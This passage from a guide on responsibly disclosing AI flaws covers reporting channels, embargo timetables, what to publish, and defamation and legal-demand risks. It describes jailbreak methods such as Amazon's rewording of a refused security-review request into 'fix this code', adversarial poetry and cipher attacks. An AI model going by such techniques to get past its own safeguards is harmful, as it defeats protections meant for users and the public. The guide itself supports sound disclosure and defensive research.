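| Google | Bounty for AI products | The feedback tool in the product |
| Meta | Bug bounty, which has covered extraction of training data | A feedback form listed in Llama's use policies |
| Microsoft | Security Response Center portal | The same portal for flaws with a security effect; product feedback for other bad answers |

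Before using a bounty program, a researcher who wants to publish should check its secrecy terms.

Companies' promises about speed mostly concern emergencies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, the company promised to start deploying protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It set no deadline for ordinary reports. Companies revise these promises, so the researcher should save a copy of any stated response time on the day they send the report. A company will find it harder to explain missing its own deadline than missing one the researcher chose.

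### Flaws that several companies share

If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, the first company to fix it may reveal it to people who would attack the other three. The researcher should tell all four on the same day and propose the same publication date to each. To do that, the researcher has to know which models have the flaw, and testing each one may breach another contract. It is safer to send the prompt to the other developers and let them try it on their own systems.

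A coordination center such as CERT/CC can contact the vendors for a researcher, set a common disclosure date and publish a note about the flaw. It can also try to reach a company that has ignored the researcher. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on products including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. But it mainly handles security flaws and may decline a report that a model gives wrong drug doses. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a center specifically for AI flaws, with a standard report form.

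Developers also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but a researcher cannot assume that a report to one member will reach the other members or a small startup whose product is built on a member's model.

The US government added another route on July 14, 2026, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse called for by a June 2 executive order. Its members include the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their job is to coordinate scanning for software flaws, confirm the flaws and organize patch distribution, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports.

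AI companies created much of the need for it by using their own models to find bugs. Anthropic estimated that its Mythos Preview model had found 6,202 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Simon and colleagues report that maintainers had confirmed fixes for only 97 of them by May 22, 2026, although Anthropic was also disclosing the flaws slowly to avoid overwhelming the maintainers.

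It is less clear what Gold Eagle can do for someone who has found a jailbreak. In June, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that the clearinghouse would probably sort reports of jailbreaks and other threats to AI models, but the launch announcement mentioned only cyber vulnerabilities. Three days after the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how private participants would join or how it would protect sensitive reports. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described Gold Eagle as one of several new options for companies.

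An academic with a jailbreak should therefore start with the developers and CERT/CC. The NSA's role is another reason for caution, since the agency also breaks into foreign computers and could use an unpatched flaw to do so.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a private report about one jailbreak led the US government to force two AI models offline within days. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking requests.

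#### What Amazon found

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 within days of its release. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read their paper and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* on the company's site. The researchers tested the model on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code." They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. Anthropic later added that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

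*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

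#### The directive and Anthropic's reply

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

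Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling a model over a finding like this one would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

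Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the company had at first refused to act on the report, but a source close to Anthropic denied this.

#### Moussouris and the administration

Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and asked for her opinion. In an Atlantic interview that Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, she said Anthropic was not paying her. She concluded that the prompts were ordinary defensive work and did not bypass a guardrail. She argued that people who defend software need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the repair, and that removing that ability would make the model worse at defense.

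The administration responded with a political label. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials regarded an expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat." The article did not name the expert, but Axios' next one described someone who had helped create the Defense Department's bug bounty and served on government advisory boards, and both details fit Moussouris. Her politics had no bearing on whether "fix this code" was dangerous, and the label could discourage other experts from giving an opinion in the next dispute. She does not appear to have lost a formal position because of it. After the models returned, her company biography still listed a seat on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

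She was right about how much danger the finding revealed, which was the main technical question. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that also said other models could reproduce the findings and called for an end to the restrictions. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's paper, though, which weakens their support.

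Her claim that nobody had bypassed a guardrail is harder to accept. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic later called it a bypass too, but a minor one. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, and Amazon's prompts had got past only that margin.

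#### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company trained a new classifier, but that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA asked for further fixes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

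The final classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also interrupted harmless coding work more often, and Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to an older model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the change slowed defenders while attackers could use other models.

Amazon had followed the first rule of coordinated disclosure by telling the developer. But Anthropic had only days to assess the report before the government acted on it, and the two companies had no shared scale for judging how serious the flaw was. An outside researcher is unlikely to have direct access to a Treasury secretary, but anyone who reports a jailbreak to a government should explain what it lets the model do that a weaker model cannot. The researcher should also tell the developer which agencies have the report and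 whether the developer may show it to outsiders.

### CNAS's proposals

CNAS published its proposals on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Staff would reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity, share the result within the government and authorize public disclosure. The response would depend on the severity, ranging from a simple patch to identity checks for users or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. If a jailbreak made cyberattacks easier, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defenses.

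CNAS proposed four criteria for judging severity. Four days later, Anthropic published a similar draft that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Question about the jailbreak | CNAS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Universality | Breadth of capability gain |
| How dangerous are the results, compared with what other tools offer? | Unlocks | Capability gain |
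| How easily can other people get it? | Diffusion | Discoverability |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | Depth | No separate criterion |
| How much skill and effort does an attack take? | No separate criterion | Ease of weaponization |

Either scale would have helped in June. Amazon's technique would have scored low on danger because other models could do the same work, and officials would have had to explain why they were treating it as an emergency.

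The scales are much less useful for the medical chatbots. Wrong dosage advice gives an attacker no new ability, so the flaw would score close to zero even if it killed a child. Developers need a separate way to rank flaws that hurt their own users.

CNAS's proposal that agencies should "authorize public disclosure" also needs limits. Officials have good reason to control when they release jailbreaks they hold. But if the rule extended to independent researchers, the government could delay papers that embarrassed it or a favored company. In the United States, extending the rule this way would probably violate the First Amendment.

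### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing Windows zero-days, which are flaws the vendor has no patch for. Each release included working attack code. By late May the researcher had published six zero-days. Attackers had used the three from April in real intrusions, and the three from May still had no patches.

Microsoft responded on May 27 with *A shared responsibility* (2026), which said the company had received no details before publication and had put its security teams to work around the clock. It called such releases "never justifiable" and said Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity." Many security researchers read this as a threat against Nightmare Eclipse.

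Nightmare Eclipse gave a different account, claiming to have reported the flaws to Microsoft first. The researcher said Microsoft then deleted the account used for those reports, withheld bounty payments and removed a credit from at least one security notice. "You literally deleted the Microsoft account I used to report bugs", the researcher wrote in a post that Notebookcheck quoted. Microsoft told The Record that it does not remove accounts from its researcher portal and could not tell which account the researcher meant.

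Nobody outside the dispute has established which account is true. A dated confirmation of receipt for each flaw would have done much to settle the question, so researchers should keep such confirmations where the company cannot delete them. Other researchers had made milder complaints about Microsoft, including that it patched bugs without telling the people who had reported them. Those complaints make the researcher's account more plausible but do not prove it.

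Even if Microsoft did close the account, publishing attack code was a bad response because it harmed Windows users, who had no part in the dispute. Nightmare Eclipse could have reported the flaws to CERT/CC, or warned the public about them without releasing working code. The researcher also threatened to release another flaw on the day of Microsoft's July patches and to "make sure your bones are shattered that day", which is hard to reconcile with good-faith research.

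Microsoft made its position worse by mentioning criminal cases in a post about disclosure. On June 1 it said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing security research, though it would still work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed customers. It also admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short", according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. Nightmare Eclipse claimed that other researchers had by then begun handing over flaws of their own, which, if true, means the post had driven reports away from Microsoft.

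In September the researcher turned out to be Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*. The researcher released another exploit in November, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*.

### A timetable for the three medical chatbots

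Suppose the invented team finishes testing in early March 2027 and has found dangerous answers from all three chatbots. It chooses a 45-day embargo because patients are at risk now and Companies A and B can update their own servers quickly. This period matches CERT/CC's policy and is close to the 30 business days that the EU's code of practice normally allows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
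| March 15 | The team sends each company a report on its own product and proposes to publish on April 29. |
| March 17 | A replies with a case number and a named contact. |
| March 19 | C replies that it can release a corrected model but cannot change downloaded copies. It agrees that the team may send A the jailbreaks that worked on C's model, so that A can try them itself. |
| March 22 | B has not answered after five working days. The team writes to B's security and customer support addresses. |
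| March 29 | B is still silent. The team sends a letter by tracked mail, asks CERT/CC to try B, and informs a health regulator. |
| April 13 | A says it has changed its chatbot. With A's permission, the team reruns the six prompts that failed, 100 times each. Five now get safe answers every time. A asks for two more weeks to fix the sixth and explains how it will do so. The team agrees. |
| April 20 | C releases a corrected model and puts a warning on the download page for the old one. |
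| April 22 | The team sends each company the passages about its product and asks for factual corrections within a week. It does not ask for approval. |
| April 29 | The team publishes its results for B and C, with the dates of its messages to B, and says that results for another product will follow. |
| May 13 | The team publishes its results for A, whether or not A has fixed the last prompt. |

B gets no extra time for failing to reply, since a company could otherwise delay publication indefinitely by ignoring messages. Publishing B's results would also help attackers little, because the team typed only ordinary questions into B's app. If B answers on April 28 and asks for 90 more days, the team can offer the same two weeks it gave A, provided B explains what it is fixing and immediately puts a warning in the app.

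## What to publish and what to withhold

Researchers can warn about a flaw in an AI system without showing how to exploit it. They have to decide whether to name the company, give success rates, describe the method, print the prompts and release the code. Each of these details makes the finding easier to check, but some also help attackers. Researchers can publish nearly everything about a system that gives wrong drug doses in reply to ordinary questions, but they need to be much more cautious with a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions.

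### Naming the company

Users can act on a warning only if they know which product it concerns, and other researchers need the name to repeat the test. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from McGill University in Canada, names the chatbots it tested: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI.

Naming companies can also show attackers which product is weakest. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in language models, keeps the list matching models to companies in a restricted archive open only to peer reviewers and the affected companies. Withholding names makes sense while a company is still fixing a serious jailbreak, but when ordinary use causes the harm, it mostly protects the company.

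Leaving the company's name out of a paper also gives the researcher less legal protection than it seems to. The company can still sue for defamation if readers can work out which one it is, and a description such as "a medical chatbot that reorders prescriptions" might fit only one product. If it fits several, readers may suspect the wrong company.

### Giving success rates

A success rate helps users judge how worried to be and gives an attacker little information except which model to try first. It is much more informative when reported with the number of attempts.

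*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would answer dangerous requests written as verse. The researchers wrote 20 poems and ran each one once on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62 percent of the replies were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none. But 20 poems is a small sample, and a model with a true failure rate of 85 percent would still fail on all of them about 4 percent of the time.

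The team also had an AI model turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 67 percent of these and GPT-5 nano on 1.5 percent. The average failure rate for all the models rose from 8 percent in prose to 43 percent in verse. These figures are a better guide to how the models behave, because the prompts cover more subjects and the researchers did not pick them by hand.

Some press coverage used the wrong number. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, reported that the handwritten poems worked in roughly 90 percent of cases, but only four of the 25 models had failure rates above 90 percent. Authors can't control headlines, but they can put the average and the sample size in the first sentence of the abstract.

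### Describing the method

A general description of a jailbreak lets other developers look for the same weakness. Exact steps help them more, and help attackers too.

Sometimes even a general description reveals most of the method. The title of the poetry study reveals that verse can get past a model's safeguards. The researchers said the poems were too dangerous to share and that writing one is "probably easier than one might think", according to WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). They gave this ease as their reason for caution, but it also means that withholding the poems does little to stop someone who can write new ones.

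*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that secrecy offers limited protection when anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. This is persuasive for a method already in circulation, but less so for a new one, since an attacker still has to think of it. Researchers with a new method should name only the general type of attack until the embargo ends, then decide whether the exact steps would help defenders enough to justify publishing them.

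*ADVERSA* (2026) notified no companies, giving as its reason that earlier papers had already described the types of jailbreak it used. But a company that knows about a type of jailbreak may not know that its current model fails on particular prompts, and an email to tell it would have taken little effort.

### Releasing prompts

Other researchers need the exact prompts to repeat a test, but an attacker can use them against a chatbot. Authors have made very different choices about how much to publish.

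Bisconti and colleagues printed only a harmless example, a poem that asks for a cake recipe. *ADVERSA* withholds the prompts that worked, but its author offers them to researchers who ask. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* prints templates with the harmful parts removed. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reproduces every prompt word for word, but its authors first informed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek.

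*Unvalidated Trust* makes cleaned-up prompts public and restricts access to the full transcripts. It also offers reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. Anyone who later receives the files can compute the code again and confirm that nobody has changed them. In a legal dispute, the researchers could use this to prove that they did not alter the evidence after the company complained.

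If the author alone decides who receives material shared on request, the author could turn away critics. A university library or a journal could handle the requests instead.

### Releasing code

Attack code lets someone with no skill run thousands of attempts. *Break Me If You Can* came with complete source code for both the attack and a proposed defense. Public code helps small developers whom the researchers would never think to contact, but large developers can get the code privately. Publishing code also carries somewhat more legal risk than publishing a description, because Section 1201 bans supplying circumvention tools.

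Code that grades answers and calculates the results is different. It lets readers check the arithmetic and gives attackers almost nothing.

For the invented study of medical chatbots, the choices come out as follows.

| Detail | 540 ordinary questions | 60 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Company and model version | Publish | Publish after the embargo |
| Success rate | Publish | Publish |
| Method | Publish | General type only |
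| Prompts | Publish all of them | Share with the companies and vetted researchers |
| Code | Publish the grading code | Withhold any script that generates attacks |

The team has no obvious date for releasing the jailbreaks, because they will keep working on downloaded copies of Company C's model. If the team publishes any of the chatbots' replies, it should put the correct dose beside each wrong one, in case a parent finds the page through a search engine.

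### How companies have replied to academics

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a full disclosure timetable. The researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output text it had memorized in training, and recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and allowed 90 days, until November 28. They published that month and described the attack openly.

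The 90 days did not keep the flaw entirely secret, because other people had posted the same trick online in early August, before the team told OpenAI. Those people had not realized that the output was training data. Seven of the ten authors were affiliated with Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and the paper lists their affiliations on its first page. Researchers should always state such a connection, because a company that disputes a finding will look for one.

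Later teams have had mixed replies. The poetry researchers contacted all nine companies before publishing and heard back only from Anthropic, which said it was reviewing the findings, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025). Google DeepMind later said it was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content". The researchers' paper doesn't mention notifying anyone, so anyone who reads only the paper can't tell that they contacted the companies.

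*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a much fuller account. Its authors emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, got no meaningful answer, and then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses they found on papers. They reported the jailbreak to Google twice through Gemini's feedback tool without a reply. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report to the responsible teams. The authors said they were "not releasing our findings for now", which must mean the details, since the title already names the kind of attack.

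A security flaw that affected many companies got a better response. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how someone watching encrypted traffic could guess the subject of a chatbot conversation. The authors notified 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the flaw in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined to fix it, and several never answered repeated messages. The disclosure statement names the four that acted but not those that declined or never answered, whose customers most needed a warning.

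Evidence of actual harm may get a company's attention. In May 2026 a researcher named Green reported a weakness in how companies protect their models' hidden reasoning, and said the providers acknowledged no security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) followed up by searching public datasets and found 182 credentials, including passwords, and 367 pieces of personal information. The researchers kept this material in an isolated system and told the affected companies before publishing. Every model provider acknowledged the report, and afterward the attacks stopped working. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the providers fixed the problem because of the report.

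### What conferences require

Leading conferences make authors explain many of these choices, and security conferences are the strictest. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system to protect its users, usually by telling the vendor. It considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication reasonable. Authors must say in the submitted paper what they have done or plan to do about the flaw. Since 2025, USENIX Security has required authors to discuss ethics in every paper and explain how they will share their data and code. They must justify anything they withhold.

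Machine-learning conferences ask more about the effects of the research than about notifying companies. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers that lack its checklist, which covers possible harmful uses, safeguards on the release of risky data or models, and error bars. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. ICML requires a statement about the work's effects on society. ICLR has a code of ethics and encourages authors to add statements on ethics and reproducibility. Conferences revise these rules for each edition. Authors should read the current call for papers before they start testing, because by the submission deadline it may be too late to give a company 90 days' notice.

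Reviewers rarely check an ethics statement against a contract, so authors have to do that themselves. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) says that its authors reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on January 21, 2026, and that they worked in "strict adherence to providers' Terms of Service". Usage policies generally forbid jailbreaks, so the second claim is doubtful unless the companies gave permission. It would have been safer to say that the team used its own paid accounts, because an inaccurate claim of compliance makes it easy for a company's lawyer to attack the authors' honesty.

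### What counts as defamation

In the United States, a company suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about it to someone else, was at least careless in doing so, and caused it harm. A company that counts as a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Courts differ on when a company is a public figure, so researchers should not rely on the higher standard. A false statement about a product can also lead to a claim of disparagement, which usually requires proof of a specific financial loss. Tesla alleged both defamation and disparagement in its letter to Dan O'Dowd.

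English law is harder on defendants, who have to prove that what they wrote was true or establish another defense. A company can sue there only if the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. The Defamation Act 2013 also protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals, unless the author acted with malice. That protection may not cover a conference paper, and it would not cover a blog post about one.

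#### Facts and opinions

"Six of 540 replies recommended more than the safe maximum" is a statement of fact that a court can check against the log. "We would not let a parent rely on this chatbot" is an opinion, which US law protects if the paper accurately states the facts behind it. "Company A knew about the danger and hid it" is a factual claim about what people at the company knew, which testing the chatbot cannot prove. Adding "in our opinion" would not protect the claim, because the Supreme Court held in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990) that a statement of opinion can imply a false claim of fact.

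Courts give scientists some room to draw contested conclusions. In ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics (2013), a federal appeals court in New York considered a journal article comparing drugs for premature babies. It treated the article's conclusions much like opinions, because they concerned an open scientific question and the authors had described their data and methods accurately. Researchers who leave out their methods would have trouble using this argument.

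Product reviewers have also won on appeal. In 2020, X.Labs marketed a device called Feevr as a way to detect fevers in crowds. The review site IPVM questioned the device's accuracy based on its technical specifications and the company's limited test results, and X.Labs sued. The trial judge let most of the case go ahead. The Ninth Circuit reversed because X.Labs had not adequately alleged that anything in the reviews was false, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyers represented IPVM (*Ninth Circuit rules in favor of tech review website in defamation suit*). The ruling does not bind other courts.

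#### Why precise numbers help

An imprecise phrase can lead to years of litigation. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers. After defending the sentence for more than a decade, the magazine's publisher won in the Supreme Court in 1984 because imprecise wording did not prove actual malice.

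Dates and version numbers matter because companies keep changing their products. The claim "Company A's chatbot recommends four times the safe dose" may be false by the day the paper appears, but it will stay true if written as "On March 3, 2027, Company A's chatbot recommended four times the safe dose." The sample size shows readers whether the result comes from 20 attempts or 2,000, and an error range shows how far chance could have moved it.

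Stating a finding's limits can also help show that a researcher was not reckless. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that when radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, the court found no actual malice, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. But a general disclaimer won't excuse a specific false claim.

Authors should also check their text against their tables. Bisconti and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude models gave unsafe answers to between 45 and 55 percent of the handwritten poems, but their table gives 10, 35 and 45 percent for the three models. This looks like an innocent slip, and a reader can correct it from the table. But it overstates a fault in a named company's products, and a lawyer preparing a complaint would look for errors like this.

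### MeetingTV's suit against Koi Security

A current lawsuit concerns a published finding that a company says is false. On December 30, 2025, Koi Security published a report on DarkSpectre, a hacking group it linked to China. The report listed a web domain belonging to MeetingTV, an American videoconferencing startup, as an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that security products use to recognize an attack.

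MeetingTV says security companies around the world copied the listing and blocked its service. On February 12, after MeetingTV complained, Koi removed the domain and wrote that it had found "no evidence" connecting it to the hackers. By early June, some security companies had lowered their warnings but others had not, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026).

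MeetingTV sued Koi over a report on March 18, 2026, in federal court in Southern California. In May it added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi the month before, as a defendant. MeetingTV blames the report's alleged false attributions on an unverified output from Koi's AI system, Wings. According to TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance*, MeetingTV also says that a browser extension central to the report's argument did not exist and that Koi never contacted it before publishing. Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's court filings that AI had caused the error.

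The defendants say that the report never accused MeetingTV itself of hacking and that cybersecurity research is protected speech. Koi adds that other companies had their own reasons to block MeetingTV, including an earlier report by the security firm Proofpoint. In a motion to dismiss the amended complaint, Palo Alto Networks called the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging," according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. It also argued that researchers need protection when they make analytical errors in good faith. No ruling on that motion had appeared by early December 2026.

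The argument about good-faith errors is the better one, because legal liability for every honest mistake would discourage people from publishing warnings that protect the public. The claim that the report did not accuse MeetingTV is weaker, since such a list is meant to tell readers which domains to distrust. Koi's correction makes it harder for the defendants to argue that the listing was accurate, though it also shows Koi was willing to fix an error. The court may still have to decide how carefully Koi had checked its work.

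An AI evaluation can go wrong in the same way if a model grades the answers and nobody checks its grades. Bisconti and colleagues used three AI judges and had people label 600 of the replies. The medical team has few enough dangerous answers that a pharmacist can check every one before the paper names a company. The pharmacist should also check a sample of the answers graded as safe, because errors there would make a product look safer than it is.

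### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the medical team's draft says, "Company C's chatbot poisons one child in 20." Company C's model is the only one that received all 600 prompts. It gave a dangerous dose in response to 9 of the 540 ordinary questions and 21 of the 60 jailbreaks. The "one in 20" figure combines the two groups, for a total of 30 in 600.

The sentence is false in several ways. No child took medicine, so the chatbot poisoned nobody. Most of the dangerous answers came from jailbreaks, which a worried parent wouldn't type. The present tense also implies the result applies to every version of the model, including the corrected one C released in April.

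The team should report the two groups of prompts separately:

- **Ordinary questions:** 9 ÷ 540 = 1.7 percent
- **Jailbreaks:** 21 ÷ 60 = 35 percent

It can then calculate a 95 percent interval for each with the Wilson formula, which works well for rare events. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the ordinary questions, this comes to (0.0202 ± 0.0114) ÷ 1.0071, or about 0.9 to 3.1 percent. For the jailbreaks, the range is about 24 to 48 percent, which is much wider because there were only 60 of them.

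The corrected version could read: "Between March 1 and March 5, 2027, we ran the then-current version of Company C's model on our own computers. It recommended more than the maximum dose in our reference guide in 9 of 540 ordinary questions (1.7 percent; 95 percent interval 0.9 to 3.1) and in 21 of 60 jailbreak attempts (35 percent; 24 to 48)." The paper should give the exact version number and name the guide. It should also say that the team wrote the questions, because real parents may ask different things and the interval accounts only for chance.

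The team should be just as careful about comparing companies. Company A's chatbot gave dangerous answers to 6 of the same 540 questions, compared with 9 for Company C's. These results show that both chatbots sometimes recommend dangerous doses, but they don't show that C's is worse, let alone "50 percent more dangerous." If the two were equally unreliable, 15 failures would still split 9 to 6 or more unevenly about 60 percent of the time.

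## Responding to a legal demand

A researcher who receives a demand letter should save every record, stop using the company's service, and find a lawyer before answering. In the first few days, frightened people make serious mistakes, such as deleting data, sending an apology that amounts to a confession, or withdrawing a correct paper to meet a deadline the company made up. Deciding whether to correct, delay or publish can usually wait until someone has checked what the company alleges.

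### The first days

In the United States, people must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a letter threatening one usually triggers that duty. The researcher should turn off automatic deletion in email and chat, keep the test logs unaltered, and save the letter with its envelope or email headers. Some companies demand that the recipient delete everything taken from their systems. Complying could destroy the researcher's best evidence, and courts can penalize people who destroy evidence. It is safer to restrict access to the data and let the lawyers agree on what happens to it.

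Anyone can copy a law firm's letterhead, so the researcher should look up the lawyer in the state bar's public directory and call the firm on a number that didn't come from the letter.

A one-line acknowledgment that the letter arrived does no harm, but an explanation might be used against the researcher. Someone who writes "I knew your terms banned this, but it was for safety" has admitted to a knowing breach. Messages between co-authors can contain similar admissions, and the company can usually demand them in a lawsuit. A researcher's conversations with their own lawyer are generally confidential.

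The deadline in a demand letter is only the sender's choice. Tesla gave the Dawn Project 24 hours, and the group left its video up. A court deadline is not up to the sender. Gibson Dunn's *NOTICE TO DEFENDANTS*, which the law firm posted for the people its client SharkNinja was suing in Florida, gives them 21 days from receiving the complaint to respond in court.

| Document (US) | Usual time to respond | If the researcher does nothing |
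|---|---|---|
| Demand letter | Whatever the sender chose | No automatic penalty, but the company may sue |
| Copyright takedown notice | No fixed deadline for a counter-notice | The material usually stays down |
| Federal subpoena for documents | 14 days to object, or less if the documents are due sooner | The researcher may lose the right to object |
| Federal lawsuit | 21 days | The company can ask to win by default |

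A company that goes silent for months after sending a letter may still sue. It has a year to sue for defamation in California and New York, and two years from the act or the discovery of the damage to sue under the CFAA. According to Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026), Anthropic first asked Abnormal informally to change its logo, then sent a formal demand in November 2025. Abnormal refused again in April, the two sides talked in June, and Anthropic had sued by late July. The dispute was about trademarks, not research, but it shows how slowly a serious threat can develop.

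Next, the researcher and a lawyer should list each legal claim, the facts alleged in support, and each demand. *My Cease & Desist from AudioEye* (Roselli, 2022) includes an example of such a letter. AudioEye sells software meant to make websites accessible to disabled people, and Adrian Roselli had criticized it on his blog. The company's lawyers alleged defamation and interference with prospective business, demanded that he remove the posts immediately, and told him to preserve his documents. They also complained about lists on other websites, which they said he had republished. Someone in his position needs to know which sentences the company calls false and who wrote them. If the company doesn't identify any, the lawyer can ask in the first reply.

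The researcher should tell the university and the co-authors on the day the letter arrives, even if it names only one person. A co-author who hasn't heard about it might delete files or write an angry post. The journal and the funder may also need to know, but the lawyer should decide what to send them. The university will be easier to persuade if it already knows about the study. Otherwise, an administrator may read the company's description first. Pisaniello and colleagues recommend telling the institution early, before any threat.

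### Why the university's lawyer may not be enough

University lawyers represent the university. One researcher told Pisaniello and colleagues that institutional lawyers "are not there to protect the researcher", and participants' experiences with them were more often bad than good. Some universities did defend their researchers well, against legal letters and in court.

The researcher's and the university's interests often match, since a university that employs the researcher may be liable too. But they can diverge quickly. The university might want to withdraw a paper to protect a donation from the company, or argue that a graduate student who opened an account at home was acting alone. The university also controls the confidentiality of the researcher's conversations with its lawyer, and can choose to disclose what the researcher said. The researcher should therefore begin by asking the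 lawyer, "Do you represent me personally?" and get the answer in writing.

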